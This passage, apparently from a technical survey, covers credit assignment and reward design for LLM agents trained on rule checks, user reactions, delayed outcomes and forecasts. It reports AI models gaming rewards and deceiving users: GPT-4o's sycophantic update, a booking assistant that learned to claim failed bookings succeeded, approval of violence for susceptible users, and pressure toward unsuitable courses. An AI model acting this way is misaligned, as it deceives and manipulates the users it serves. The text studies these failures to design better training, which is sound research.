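In *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes 15 true-or-false rules for each type of task before training begins. During training, a program applies these rules to every step, in place of a judge. Five rules detect useful new information, five detect completed operations such as opening a source, and five detect invalid or repeated actions. In the search tasks, the rules can examine the retrieved text but not the correct answer.

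Each step gets a small reward or penalty for the rules it triggers. Like Dr.Credit, TRCA also keeps track of what the rollout has already achieved. Let $\Phi_t$ be the weighted share of the positive rules that the rollout has satisfied by step $t$. The step then earns an extra

$$r_t^{B} = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1},$$

so satisfying the same rule again adds nothing. This resembles potential-based shaping, but TRCA doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end. The rewards therefore add up to the final share of rules satisfied, and the agent has a reason to satisfy rules even when that doesn't improve its answer.

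The approach is useful when successful rollouts are rare. In Zhang and colleagues' sample from early training, 96.5% of rollouts failed, but 72.2% of the actions in those rollouts gave a useful signal, counting actions that were merely valid. On seven sets of short factual questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TRCA answered 45.4% correctly, compared with 43.5% for HCAPO, the hindsight method from the previous section. With 7 billion parameters, TRCA led by 1.1 percentage points.

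All of these questions had known answers, which supplied the final reward. A fixed rule can detect that a passage mentions the right person and the right relationship, but it would be much less reliable at detecting that a study undermines a report's main argument. TRCA discourages broken and repeated actions using little compute, and a developer could combine it with a judge that assesses the evidence.

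### Credit for experiments

Some research agents run experiments. A failed experiment can be very useful, so immediate improvement is a poor measure of an experiment's worth. Suppose a model performs badly, and the cause is equally likely to be faulty data or a bad training setting. Training the model for longer would probably raise its score in both cases, so the agent would learn little about the cause. A short run on cleaned data would improve the score 90% of the time if the data were at fault and 10% of the time otherwise. If that run brings no improvement, the probability that the data are at fault falls from 50% to 10%, and the agent can stop cleaning data. A reward for higher scores would favour the longer training run, although it is less informative. Belief-change credit would favour the run on cleaned data, but calculating it requires knowing the true cause.

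When a research task has a score, a developer can use it to measure the quality of a whole series of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this with eight machine-learning tasks. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding model carries them out. Every model tested is paired with the same coding model, to separate the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU, and a hidden test set determines the final score.

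Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each task.

The multiplier is a grade for the whole attempt and doesn't divide credit among its experiments. A developer could estimate one experiment's value by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does. But an attempt costs $282 on average, so nine full-length continuations from a single point would cost about $2,500.

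Predictions can help judge an experiment's value with fewer resources. An experiment with a predictable result is usually not worth running, but surprise alone is a bad reward because very noisy experiments are also hard to predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and earlier results. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much of the prediction error was unavoidable because of noise. The models' error was about halfway between this limit and the error from predicting that the last score would repeat.

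Noise also affects how agents interpret their results. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored single-run improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If training rewards every apparent improvement, it will reward some changes that scored higher only by chance.

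Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from the models on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly took its test data from its own training data, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Giving an agent credit for progress on such a test could reinforce steps that don't improve the hidden score.

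Those four tasks still had a score that the evaluators could use. Many research questions have none, and TasteVal doesn't cover choosing which problem to study. It also provides little evidence about original work, because a model that classified 540 of the submissions found none that introduced a component absent from the literature.

That leaves mainly expert opinion, apart from late signs such as citations, which a later section covers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. Agreement between researchers was about 53% at first and rose to 68% after they had discussed their disagreements and only confident preferences were kept. Estimated agreement was 77% on a set of 92 comparisons limited to pairs with a large difference in score.

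The best language model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of these pairs, and most models were close to chance. If a judge that is right 60% of the time has the same error rate in both directions, $1-a-b$ is 0.2, so the training signal has a fifth of its full strength. The experts had clear preferences on these pairs, whereas a policy's own proposals for the same question would often be much closer in quality.

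## Learning from users' reactions in personal assistants

A personal assistant works for the one person who knows what they wanted, whereas a language model or an outside expert usually grades a research agent's report. The user reacts to almost everything the assistant does, for example by correcting it, rephrasing a request, buying what it recommended or closing the app. Developers can collect these reactions at almost no cost and without writing a rubric, but few are ratings and most are ambiguous.

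| Reaction | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The user liked the reply at that moment | Whether the reply was true or the advice good |
| Correction ("I said the 14th") | Something is wrong, and often what | Which earlier step caused it |
| Same request in new words | The reply probably missed the point | Whether the first wording was clear |
| New request | The user has finished with the last one | Whether they were satisfied or gave up |
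| Silence | Very little | Whether they were satisfied or gave up |
| Purchase | The user found something worth paying for | Whether a better product existed, or they sent it back |
| Return the next week | The assistant is useful or habit-forming | Which reply brought them back |

Corrections are far more common than praise. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Users refined the request or gave feedback on the reply in 26.5% of messages, repeated the request in another 4.8%, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. Ratings by button are even rarer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of the Meta AI chatbot leave a Love reaction (a heart) on about 0.1% of its messages.

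### Who reacts, and to what

Users rate an unrepresentative sample of replies. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a chat warmly. A correct answer about a tax form may satisfy a user just as much but get no reaction.

This affects training because a policy can influence who reacts. Let $s$ be the chance that a reply satisfies the user, and $q$ the chance that a satisfied user then leaves a heart. If dissatisfied users never leave one, the expected reward is $sq$, and its gradient is

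$$\nabla(sq) = q\,\nabla s + s\,\nabla q.$$

The first term rewards satisfying more users, and the second rewards getting satisfied users to leave a heart. A 10% relative rise in $q$ increases the reward as much as a 10% relative rise in $s$. The policy began to close its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" when Han and colleagues optimized too aggressively for predicted hearts.

Silence from users is ambiguous, and collecting more logs doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, and 90% of those leave without comment. If 60% of dissatisfied users also leave without comment, then 78% of the silent users were satisfied, and silence is weak evidence of satisfaction. If 95% of dissatisfied users leave without comment, the figure is 69%, and silence is very weak evidence of dissatisfaction. The logs look much the same in both cases. A survey of randomly chosen silent users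 would help, although many of them wouldn't respond.

### A grade and a hint from the next message

A written reply carries more information than a heart reaction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the model behind OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, while they use it. The system treats whatever follows an action as feedback on it, including a user's reply, a tool's output or an error message. A judge model reads the action and the message that follows, then votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the action's grade. An action would normally get −1 if the user has to ask again and +1 if a test passes.

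The judge also decides whether the next message contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" doesn't. "You should have checked the file first" does, and the judge condenses it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and gives it to the same model, which now acts as a teacher. The teacher doesn't write a new reply. It rereads the reply that the model already wrote, and at each position the system compares the probability of the likeliest tokens with the hint ($\pi_T$) and without it ($\pi_{\text{old}}$). Token $v$ then gets the advantage

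$$A_v = w_v\,\mathrm{clip}\big(\log \pi_T(v) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(v),\,-C,\,C\big).$$

The weight $w_v$ is the token's original probability, rescaled so that the weights of the most likely tokens add up to 1. The limit $C$ stops a single token from dominating the update.

Suppose the model was about to begin with "Edit" (probability 0.6) or "Open" (0.2). With the hint about checking the file, the probabilities become 0.15 and 0.7. Their logarithms change by −1.39 and +1.25, which are clipped to −1 and +1. If only these two tokens count, their original probabilities rescale to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying the clipped changes by these weights gives "Edit" an advantage of −0.75 and "Open" an advantage of +0.25. The grade instead raises or lowers the probability of the whole message. The training loss adds the two signals because grades are available at every scored turn and hints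 only at some.

A poor hint can destabilise training. When the judge offers several hints, the system picks the one that makes the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the model's own. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, picking hints at random instead raised the number of sessions needed from about 12.5 to 16.1. Choosing by overlap may favour hints that require small changes, so the system may miss a user's more fundamental objection.

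Wang and colleagues tested the system, using a policy with 4 billion parameters, on three users simulated by a larger model. The tasks were school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The users never mentioned their preference in the first message of a session. The agent was considered to have adapted once its first reply met the preference in three sessions in a row. The table shows how many sessions this took, averaged over the users and five runs. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that leave the model's weights unchanged.

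| | Grade and hint | Grade only | Hint only | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three users share one model | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Each user has a separate model | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

The figure of 10.3 sessions depends on sharing one model among users. When an assistant learned from only one person, training the weights was no faster than keeping notes, although notes take up space in every later prompt. Sharing probably helped because the three preferences belong to different tasks, so the model never had to answer the same request differently for two people. All three preferences concern style, and a simple text search could mostly check them. The measure did not include whether the mathematics or the grading was correct.

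### Learning from recorded conversations

GRPO compares several replies to one prompt, but a real user reacts to only one. Jin and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), trains on pairs of replies instead. When a user asks for a change, a model rewrites its earlier reply accordingly, and the rewrite and the original form a pair. For requests with no follow-up, a reward model ranks 64 new replies, and the best and worst form the pair. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The prompt and the reward model's input both include a summary of the user's tastes, drawn from past conversations.

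They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had OpenAI's o3 judge, from the user's point of view, whether its replies were better than ChatGPT's original ones. The win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with rewrites and to 51.3% with ranked replies. Regenerating replies without the user's comment gave 46.3%, so the comment added less than 6 points. Ten people also compared replies and preferred the two trained models to the starting model in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases.

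Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama regenerate the assistant's replies, which weakens the link to real users' reactions. A complaint about ChatGPT's reply now follows a Llama reply that may not have the same fault. The gains also depended on using reward models to remove poor rewrites and low-quality examples. The rewrites gained 23.4 points with this filter and only 2.5 without it.

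*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses a method that needs no pairs. The data are 125,528 sessions in which senior software engineers used a coding assistant for their daily work. A language model labels each round (one request and everything the assistant did in response) as positive, neutral or negative, based on the engineer's reaction. The model must quote the words that justify the label, and it chooses neutral when in doubt. It separately records whether the reaction was fair. If the assistant followed its instructions and the engineer still rejected the work, the label is negative but the reaction is marked as unreasonable.

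Excluding the opening task descriptions, 76.6% of labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers mostly went straight to the next task, so many successful rounds were probably labeled neutral. The judge was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones.

The training method, Span-KTO, gives each labelled round $S_k$ a score for how much more probable the policy makes it than a frozen copy of the starting model does:

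$$a_k = \sum_{t \in S_k} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - z_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $y_t$ is a token of the round, $x$ is the context and $z_{\text{ref}}$ is a running average over rounds. Training raises $a_k$ for positive rounds and lowers it for negative ones, while the policy imitates neutral rounds. The loss uses the positive or negative label but not the fairness label, so it would penalize the assistant for an unfair rejection unless a filter removed that round first.

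Compared with plain imitation of the sessions, Span-KTO raised the share of solved tasks from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. The SWE-bench result is some of the best evidence for learning from reactions, because the benchmark runs tests on the code and doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A simpler experiment varied how strongly the policy imitated negative rounds. Ignoring them lowered the average on three SWE-bench tests from 41.8% to 37.2%, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. A round that the user rejected evidently still contains many steps worth learning, as failed rollouts do in ALFWorld.

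Purchases offer another solution because they can be used to score replies that the customer never read. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from a shopping agent on the Chinese retail site JD.com. Its method, LOFA, keeps about 7,000 sessions that ended in a purchase and has the policy write five new replies to each recorded situation. If the product that the customer bought is at position $p$ in the new list of recommendations, the reward is $1/\log_2(p+1)$, which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. The reward is 0 if the product is missing from the top ten and −1 if the reply is in the wrong format. The purchased product therefore serves as the correct answer, and standard GRPO can train on the resulting rewards.

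At this stage, the answer key leaves out customers who bought nothing, including those the old agent served worst. It also doesn't record whether a customer would have preferred a product that the new policy ranks first but the old agent never showed. LOFA's second stage partly makes up for the missing customers by learning from what customers wrote, whether or not they bought anything. It gives a teacher the customer's next message, much as OpenClaw-RL does, and drops cases where the customer changed the subject or abandoned the task.

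| Training | Ranking of the purchased product | Complaints resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 54.7% |
| Purchases | 0.639 | 56.8% |
| Messages | 0.442 | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then messages | 0.651 | 60.2% |

The ranking column gives the average position reward on test sessions. Purchases mainly affected what the policy learned to recommend, while messages mainly affected how it learned to respond. But DeepSeek-V3.2 both identified the complaints and judged whether the new replies resolved them, which risks counting a complaint as resolved when it may not be. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day. The old agent offered sets by several brands, all marked as arriving the next day, and the customer neither replied nor bought anything, which the paper counts as a complete rejection. The trained policy recommended sets by two of the same brands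 and assured the customer that they supported 30-minute delivery. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the complaint as resolved, though nothing in the example confirms the delivery time.

### Finding what a complaint is about

All these methods attach a reaction to the turn or round just before it. Suppose an assistant notes the wrong travel date at turn 2 and then spends several turns finding good trains and hotels for that date. If the user writes "That's the wrong day" at turn 9, these methods penalize a sensible hotel search instead of the mistake at turn 2. The same complaint could also arise because the assistant's memory retrieved the date of last year's trip, or because the user asked for the 15th and now prefers the 14th.

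A judge could settle some of these cases by searching the log backwards for the first turn that contains the wrong date, and blaming nobody if the user supplied it. Blame is harder to assign when the user never stated the wish. A language model classified about two-thirds of LOFA's 8,249 examples of written feedback as concerning requirements the agent should have inferred from the customer's profile, the context or common sense. Some of these will be real oversights, but in others the customer probably thought of the requirement only after looking at the products.

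*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, a memory system that stores a user's preferences as notes and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. VARS keeps the language models fixed and learns a list of numbers for each user, called a user vector, that raises or lowers the chance of retrieving each note.

Keyword rules turn the user's next message into a reward $r$ between −1 and 1. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower the reward, and "thanks" or "continue" raise it. If the next message is on a different topic, the system shrinks the reward because the message may not be a reaction to the reply. It then estimates the share $g$ of the reward due to retrieval, using the similarity between the request and the closest note it retrieved. The advantage for retrieval is $g\,(r-b)$, where $b$ is the user's average reward so far.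 The table assumes $b$ is 0.2.

| Reaction | Closest retrieved note | $g$ | Advantage for retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Redo" ($r=-1$) | Unrelated (similarity below 0.2) | 0.9 | −1.08 |
| "Redo" ($r=-1$) | Relevant (above 0.5) | 0.2 | −0.24 |
| "Thanks" ($r=1$) | Relevant | 0.6 | +0.48 |
| "Thanks" ($r=1$) | Not relevant | 0.3 | +0.24 |

Suppose a user asks for a Python script and then writes "redo". If the system had retrieved only a note about restaurants, it probably missed a useful one, and the user vector moves sharply away from that choice. If it had retrieved "when coding, include type hints", the problem more likely came from the model that wrote the script, so the vector hardly moves. When Hao and colleagues removed $g$ in an analysis of logged sessions, the vectors grew far too large and their directions drifted.

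The rule does not distinguish relevance from correctness. A note that the user wants Python 2 is highly relevant to a request for a script, but if it is years out of date, it may be the whole reason for the complaint. VARS would still assign only 20% of the blame to retrieval. The reward also goes back no further than the previous turn.

In tests with 60 simulated users and 60 sessions each, VARS completed 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.4% for a system that writes a summary after each session and 54.3% for one with no memory. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But users wrote about 7% less with VARS than with the summaries, and fewer sessions ran out of turns (26.4% against 28.8%). Without the user vector, the same retrieval system ran out of turns in 44.3% of sessions, apparently because it retrieved too many preferences.

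### When approval becomes the target

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

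The ratings also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small test on real users went well, and OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. Its release checks didn't test for sycophancy. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much harm came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

Han and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect better. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each with real users on at least a million prompts. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. At a base rate of 0.1%, the larger increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Scores from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety fell, and the most visible change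 was a more positive, bubbly tone. Predicted hearts had seemed an excellent measure before this training, since they correlated at 0.95 with the rate of real hearts across ten earlier models that had not trained on them.

Training a chatbot on a prediction of what users like can also fail to make users like it more. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot trained to be engaging. For version 12, a reward model based on user traffic scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, but one based on internal chats did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, active users engaged 2.9% less. The developers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. This protects engagement, but it wouldn't detect flattery that users enjoy.

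In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket and its booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted approval for violence, theft or drug use, and the assistant learned to give it.

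Harmful replies emerged even when only 2% of the users in the therapy scenario rewarded them. The assistant identified those users from clues in their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. In an invented example, a responsible reply earns an average rating of 0.8 from most users and 0.3 from the susceptible 2%, while a harmful reply earns 0.1 from most users and 0.9 from the susceptible 2%. The assistant then earns the highest average rating by giving harmful replies only to the susceptible users.

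| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Responsible with everyone | 0.790 |
| Harmful with everyone | 0.116 |
| Harmful only with the susceptible 2% | 0.802 |

Targeting susceptible users raises the average reward across all conversations by only 0.012, which a developer would hardly notice. But it triples the reward in conversations with those users, from 0.3 to 0.9, and the policy gradient acts on each conversation separately.

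The safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy scenario, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

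Williams and colleagues simulated all the users, and they describe one of the four scenarios as unrealistic. They generated the susceptible users by asking for traits that implied gullibility, although the result held when the descriptions left out those traits. They didn't test real users because deploying such models repeatedly would be expensive and might be unethical. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce such strategies when the ratings reward them, but it doesn't show how often real users' ratings do so.

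### How far to trust the user's verdict

The Qwen Team nevertheless calls users the most faithful verifiers. It argues that the intent belongs to the user, so every test, rubric or reward model only approximates it. It adds that users' verdicts are fairly hard to game because they depend on whether the work was useful. The team warns against compressing those verdicts into a reward model, because a stronger policy would learn to exploit it. It prefers to train on the reactions themselves.

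The argument holds up well for the engineers, who are experts, can run the code, and usually discover bugs soon. It fails for the traveller with the phantom booking, who knows exactly what they wanted but not what happened. Users are the best judges of the subjective part of a reward, but they have limited evidence about the uncertain part and can't yet report on the delayed part.

Leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem either. Williams and colleagues trained directly on ratings with KTO, the algorithm that Span-KTO extends, and still got deception. However, they repeated the cycle, so each new policy collected ratings on its own behaviour and could build on whatever had worked, whereas the Qwen results come from a fixed set of recorded sessions. In the longer term, the team behind them plans a continuous loop in which user reactions drive each round of improvement, which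 is much closer to the conditions in which Williams and colleagues saw manipulation emerge.

Relying mainly on complaints, which are clearer than praise, wouldn't solve this either. The honest booking assistant drew complaints because it reported the error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that most attempts to train models not to manipulate have had mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations. Rewarding truthful output requires a definition of truth and can backfire by favouring subtler deception. Rewarding users' wellbeing means choosing between what they want now and what they would want on reflection.

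For some tasks, a narrower remedy is to check the assistant's messages against the developer's log, which contains facts the user never sees, such as the tool call for the failed booking. A program could give zero to any message that reports a success the tools don't confirm, whatever the user's rating, and leave the user to judge tone, detail and convenience. The program could check LOFA's promise of 30-minute delivery in the same way. A judge would have to compare the assistant's advice with the preceding tool error to catch the nudge away from booking. This remedy doesn't work for advice about a career or a relationship, because the log contains no such record to check it against.

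## Rewards that arrive late or never

Suppose a personal assistant advises an accountant to retrain as a nurse. The result of this advice can be missing from the training data for several reasons. The user might take three years to qualify and only then report how it went. The user might become a contented nurse but never tell the developer. And if the developer wants to know whether this user would have been happier as an accountant, no report can settle it, because the same person can't be observed on both paths. If the assistant chooses at random between two kinds of advice for similar users, the difference between the groups' average results estimates the average effect of the advice, but not its effect on any one person.

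### What discounting does to a long delay

Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a discount factor for every step of delay, so that earlier rewards count for more. At 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps only

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

of its value, so the agent would prefer one point now to 23,000 points then. If the early reward is a thumbs-up and the late one is how the advice turned out, the policy will learn almost entirely from the thumbs-up.

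The size of this effect depends on what the developer counts as a step. The late reward loses 1% of its value if the year between the last message and the user's report is one step, and 97% if every day is a step.

GRPO gives every step the same credit, so in effect it has no discount and a late reward keeps its full weight. But that reward also reflects everything else that happened before it arrived. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that methods which estimate each step's value from the next step's estimate can need exponentially more updates to correct their bias as the delay grows. Methods that average complete outcomes avoid this bias, but their estimates are very noisy.

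### No success yet is not failure

Developers rarely wait for every result before training. For example, they might compare two kinds of advice, A and B, by counting the successes that appear within a month.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 50% |
| Share of successes that show within a month | 80% | 30% |
| Success rate after a month | 24% | 15% |

Advice B is better than advice A, but A looks better at first because its successes show sooner. If the policy gives each kind of advice half the time and the developer scores every success that hasn't shown yet as 0, the average reward is 0.195. A has an average advantage of +0.045 and B of −0.045, so training makes A more common, even though it is the worse advice. Waiting eventually fixes this, because B's average reward passes A's once more than 60% of B's successes have shown, even if all of A's have.

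The developer can also correct the scores without waiting. Let $p$ be an action's true success rate and $q$ the probability that one of its successes would have shown by now. Give each visible success a reward of $1/q$ and everything else 0. The average reward is then

$$p\,q \times \frac{1}{q} = p.$$

Each visible success counts as 1.25 for A and 3.33 for B. The averages become 0.30 and 0.50, and the advantages −0.10 and +0.10.

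This correction, a form of inverse probability weighting, needs a separate $q$ for each action. A pooled value of 55% would give estimates of 44% for A and 27% for B, which are still in the wrong order. The correction also requires that $q$ be above zero and that a success, once visible, remain a success. This last condition fails if a user loves the first month of a nursing course and then drops out. When successes differ in size and the largest take the longest to appear, the correction undervalues slow advice.

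Developers can estimate $q$ from older cases that they followed to the end, if results still arrive at the same pace. But reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy, which may start giving a new kind of advice for which there are no older cases. The correction also adds noise. For B, the corrected reward has 5.7 times the variance of the final result, so the developer needs 5.7 times as many cases for an equally precise estimate.

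### Credit from changes in a predicted return

Training also has to assign credit for a late result to the steps that caused it. In RUDDER, Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a model to predict a rollout's return, or total reward, from the steps so far, and credit each step with the change in the prediction, much as RED does with a reward model's scores. For example, the model might predict a user's chance of having a better job in two years. The prediction starts at 0.40, rises to 0.45 when the assistant asks about savings, and falls to 0.30 when the assistant recommends a course without checking the entry requirements. The question therefore gets a credit of +0.05 and the recommendation gets −0.15, two years before anyone knows the result.

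Unlike potential-based shaping, which keeps the final reward, RUDDER replaces it with credits for individual steps. If the reward is divided ideally, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the agent can judge an action by averaging its immediate credits. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same as long as the credits in each rollout add up to its actual return. Under that condition, an inaccurate return predictor slows learning but doesn't change its goal. RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods on artificial tasks with long delays, and on Atari games it helped most where rewards came late.

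The predictor learns only from completed episodes. If results take two years, the developer must wait that long for training data, which will then come from an old policy and its users. Training on the first cases to finish would favour advice that works quickly, while counting unfinished cases as failures would repeat the mistake with A and B. Once trained, the predictor can score new conversations immediately, but those credits depend on a predicted return that the policy may learn to inflate.

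Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Reward*, use a language model to make the prediction easier to learn. Their method, LaRe, asks GPT-4o to write code $\phi$ that measures several aspects of each step. For a simulated humanoid learning to stand up, the aspects include height, stability and safe control. A small network $f$ turns these measurements into a reward for the step, and training minimises

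$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_t f(\phi(s_t,a_t))\Big)^2\Big].$$

The code reduced the humanoid's 376 state variables to about 6 measurements, whose correlation with the true step rewards averaged 0.49, compared with 0.20 for the original variables. LaRe outperformed earlier ways of dividing a return on simulated robots and multi-agent games, and on some tasks it outperformed training with the true step rewards.

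Because $R(\tau)$ is the return of a finished episode, LaRe still has to wait for outcomes. It could plausibly learn from fewer of them, since it predicts reward from a handful of measurements instead of a whole transcript. But its theory assumes that the measurements capture everything that determines the reward, and the language model that chooses them may leave out what matters most in career advice. Qu and colleagues did not test LaRe on language-model agents.

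### Learning from forecasts that have resolved

Developers can avoid waiting by training on questions about the past whose answers the model doesn't know. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, collected 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events that resolved after their model's training data ended. The model receives only news published before a cutoff date and gives a probability $p$. If $y$ is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, the reward is

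$$y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The reward is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its honest probability. On questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, from 0.247 to 0.179. Training also halved the model's calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen.

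GRPO is better suited to forecasting than to giving advice. A forecast doesn't change the event it predicts, so one election result can be used to score all the forecasts in a group.

The same outcome can also score forecasts from different dates. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to search the news and forecast 1,028 events at several points before each one resolved, which gave 3,965 training tasks. On new events, the agent's Brier score (summed over all possible answers; lower is better) fell from 0.731 to 0.626. An agent trained on one date per event scored 0.668. Using several dates improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

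Ye and colleagues also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts probabilities. If outcome $k$ has probability $q_k$, and the scores in a group would have standard deviation $\sigma_k$ when $k$ happens, the update pushes forecasts towards a probability proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$. Take an event with a 20% chance and a group of forecasts close to 20%. Their Brier scores vary four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so the division cuts the weight of the rarer outcome to a quarter. The update then treats the event as having a chance of

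$$\frac{0.2/4}{0.2/4 + 0.8} \approx 6\%.$$

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made forecasts overconfident but barely changed how often the most likely answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

To find out which steps had improved, Ye and colleagues gave different models the articles that the agent had found before and after training. The later articles improved every model's Brier score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Training on the final outcome therefore improved how the agent stated probabilities much more than how it searched. A version of the agent that kept a notebook between dates did slightly worse than the version without one. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because they reward each date separately, so a note gets no credit for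 improving a later forecast.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar training on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. It scored 0.254 (lower is better), narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But an agent that always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market's prices scored 0.189. On questions this uncertain, the training may have taught the agent mainly to be less confident.

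All this depends on questions that resolve. Turtel and colleagues use another language model to determine what happened and discard any question it can't settle with high confidence. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training on questions that are still open, with a judge scoring each segment of the agent's work against a rubric. This removes the wait, but the reward is again subjective.

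### Early measures that stand in for late ones

A surrogate is an early measure that a developer uses in place of a late outcome. For career advice, the surrogate might be whether the user enrols in a course within a month, and the outcome whether they have a better job two years later. If $a$ is the advice, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome, the developer predicts

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a] = \sum_s P(S=s \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s].$$

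Enrolment is a valid surrogate for getting a job if the advice affects employment only through enrolment, so that enrolling is equally useful whatever the assistant said to encourage it. The relation between enrolment and jobs must also hold for the users who now receive the advice. If past students did well because they were unusually determined, persuading less determined people to enrol may achieve little.

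Suppose 40% of past users who enrolled in a course got a better job, compared with 10% of those who didn't enrol. An assistant that gives encouraging advice persuades more people to take suitable courses, but further training then teaches it to pressure people into unsuitable ones, where only 15% of those who enrol benefit.

| Advice | Enrolled | Predicted better jobs | Actual better jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
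| Neutral | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Encouraging | 70% | 31% | 31% |
| Pressuring | 90% | 37% | 14.5% |

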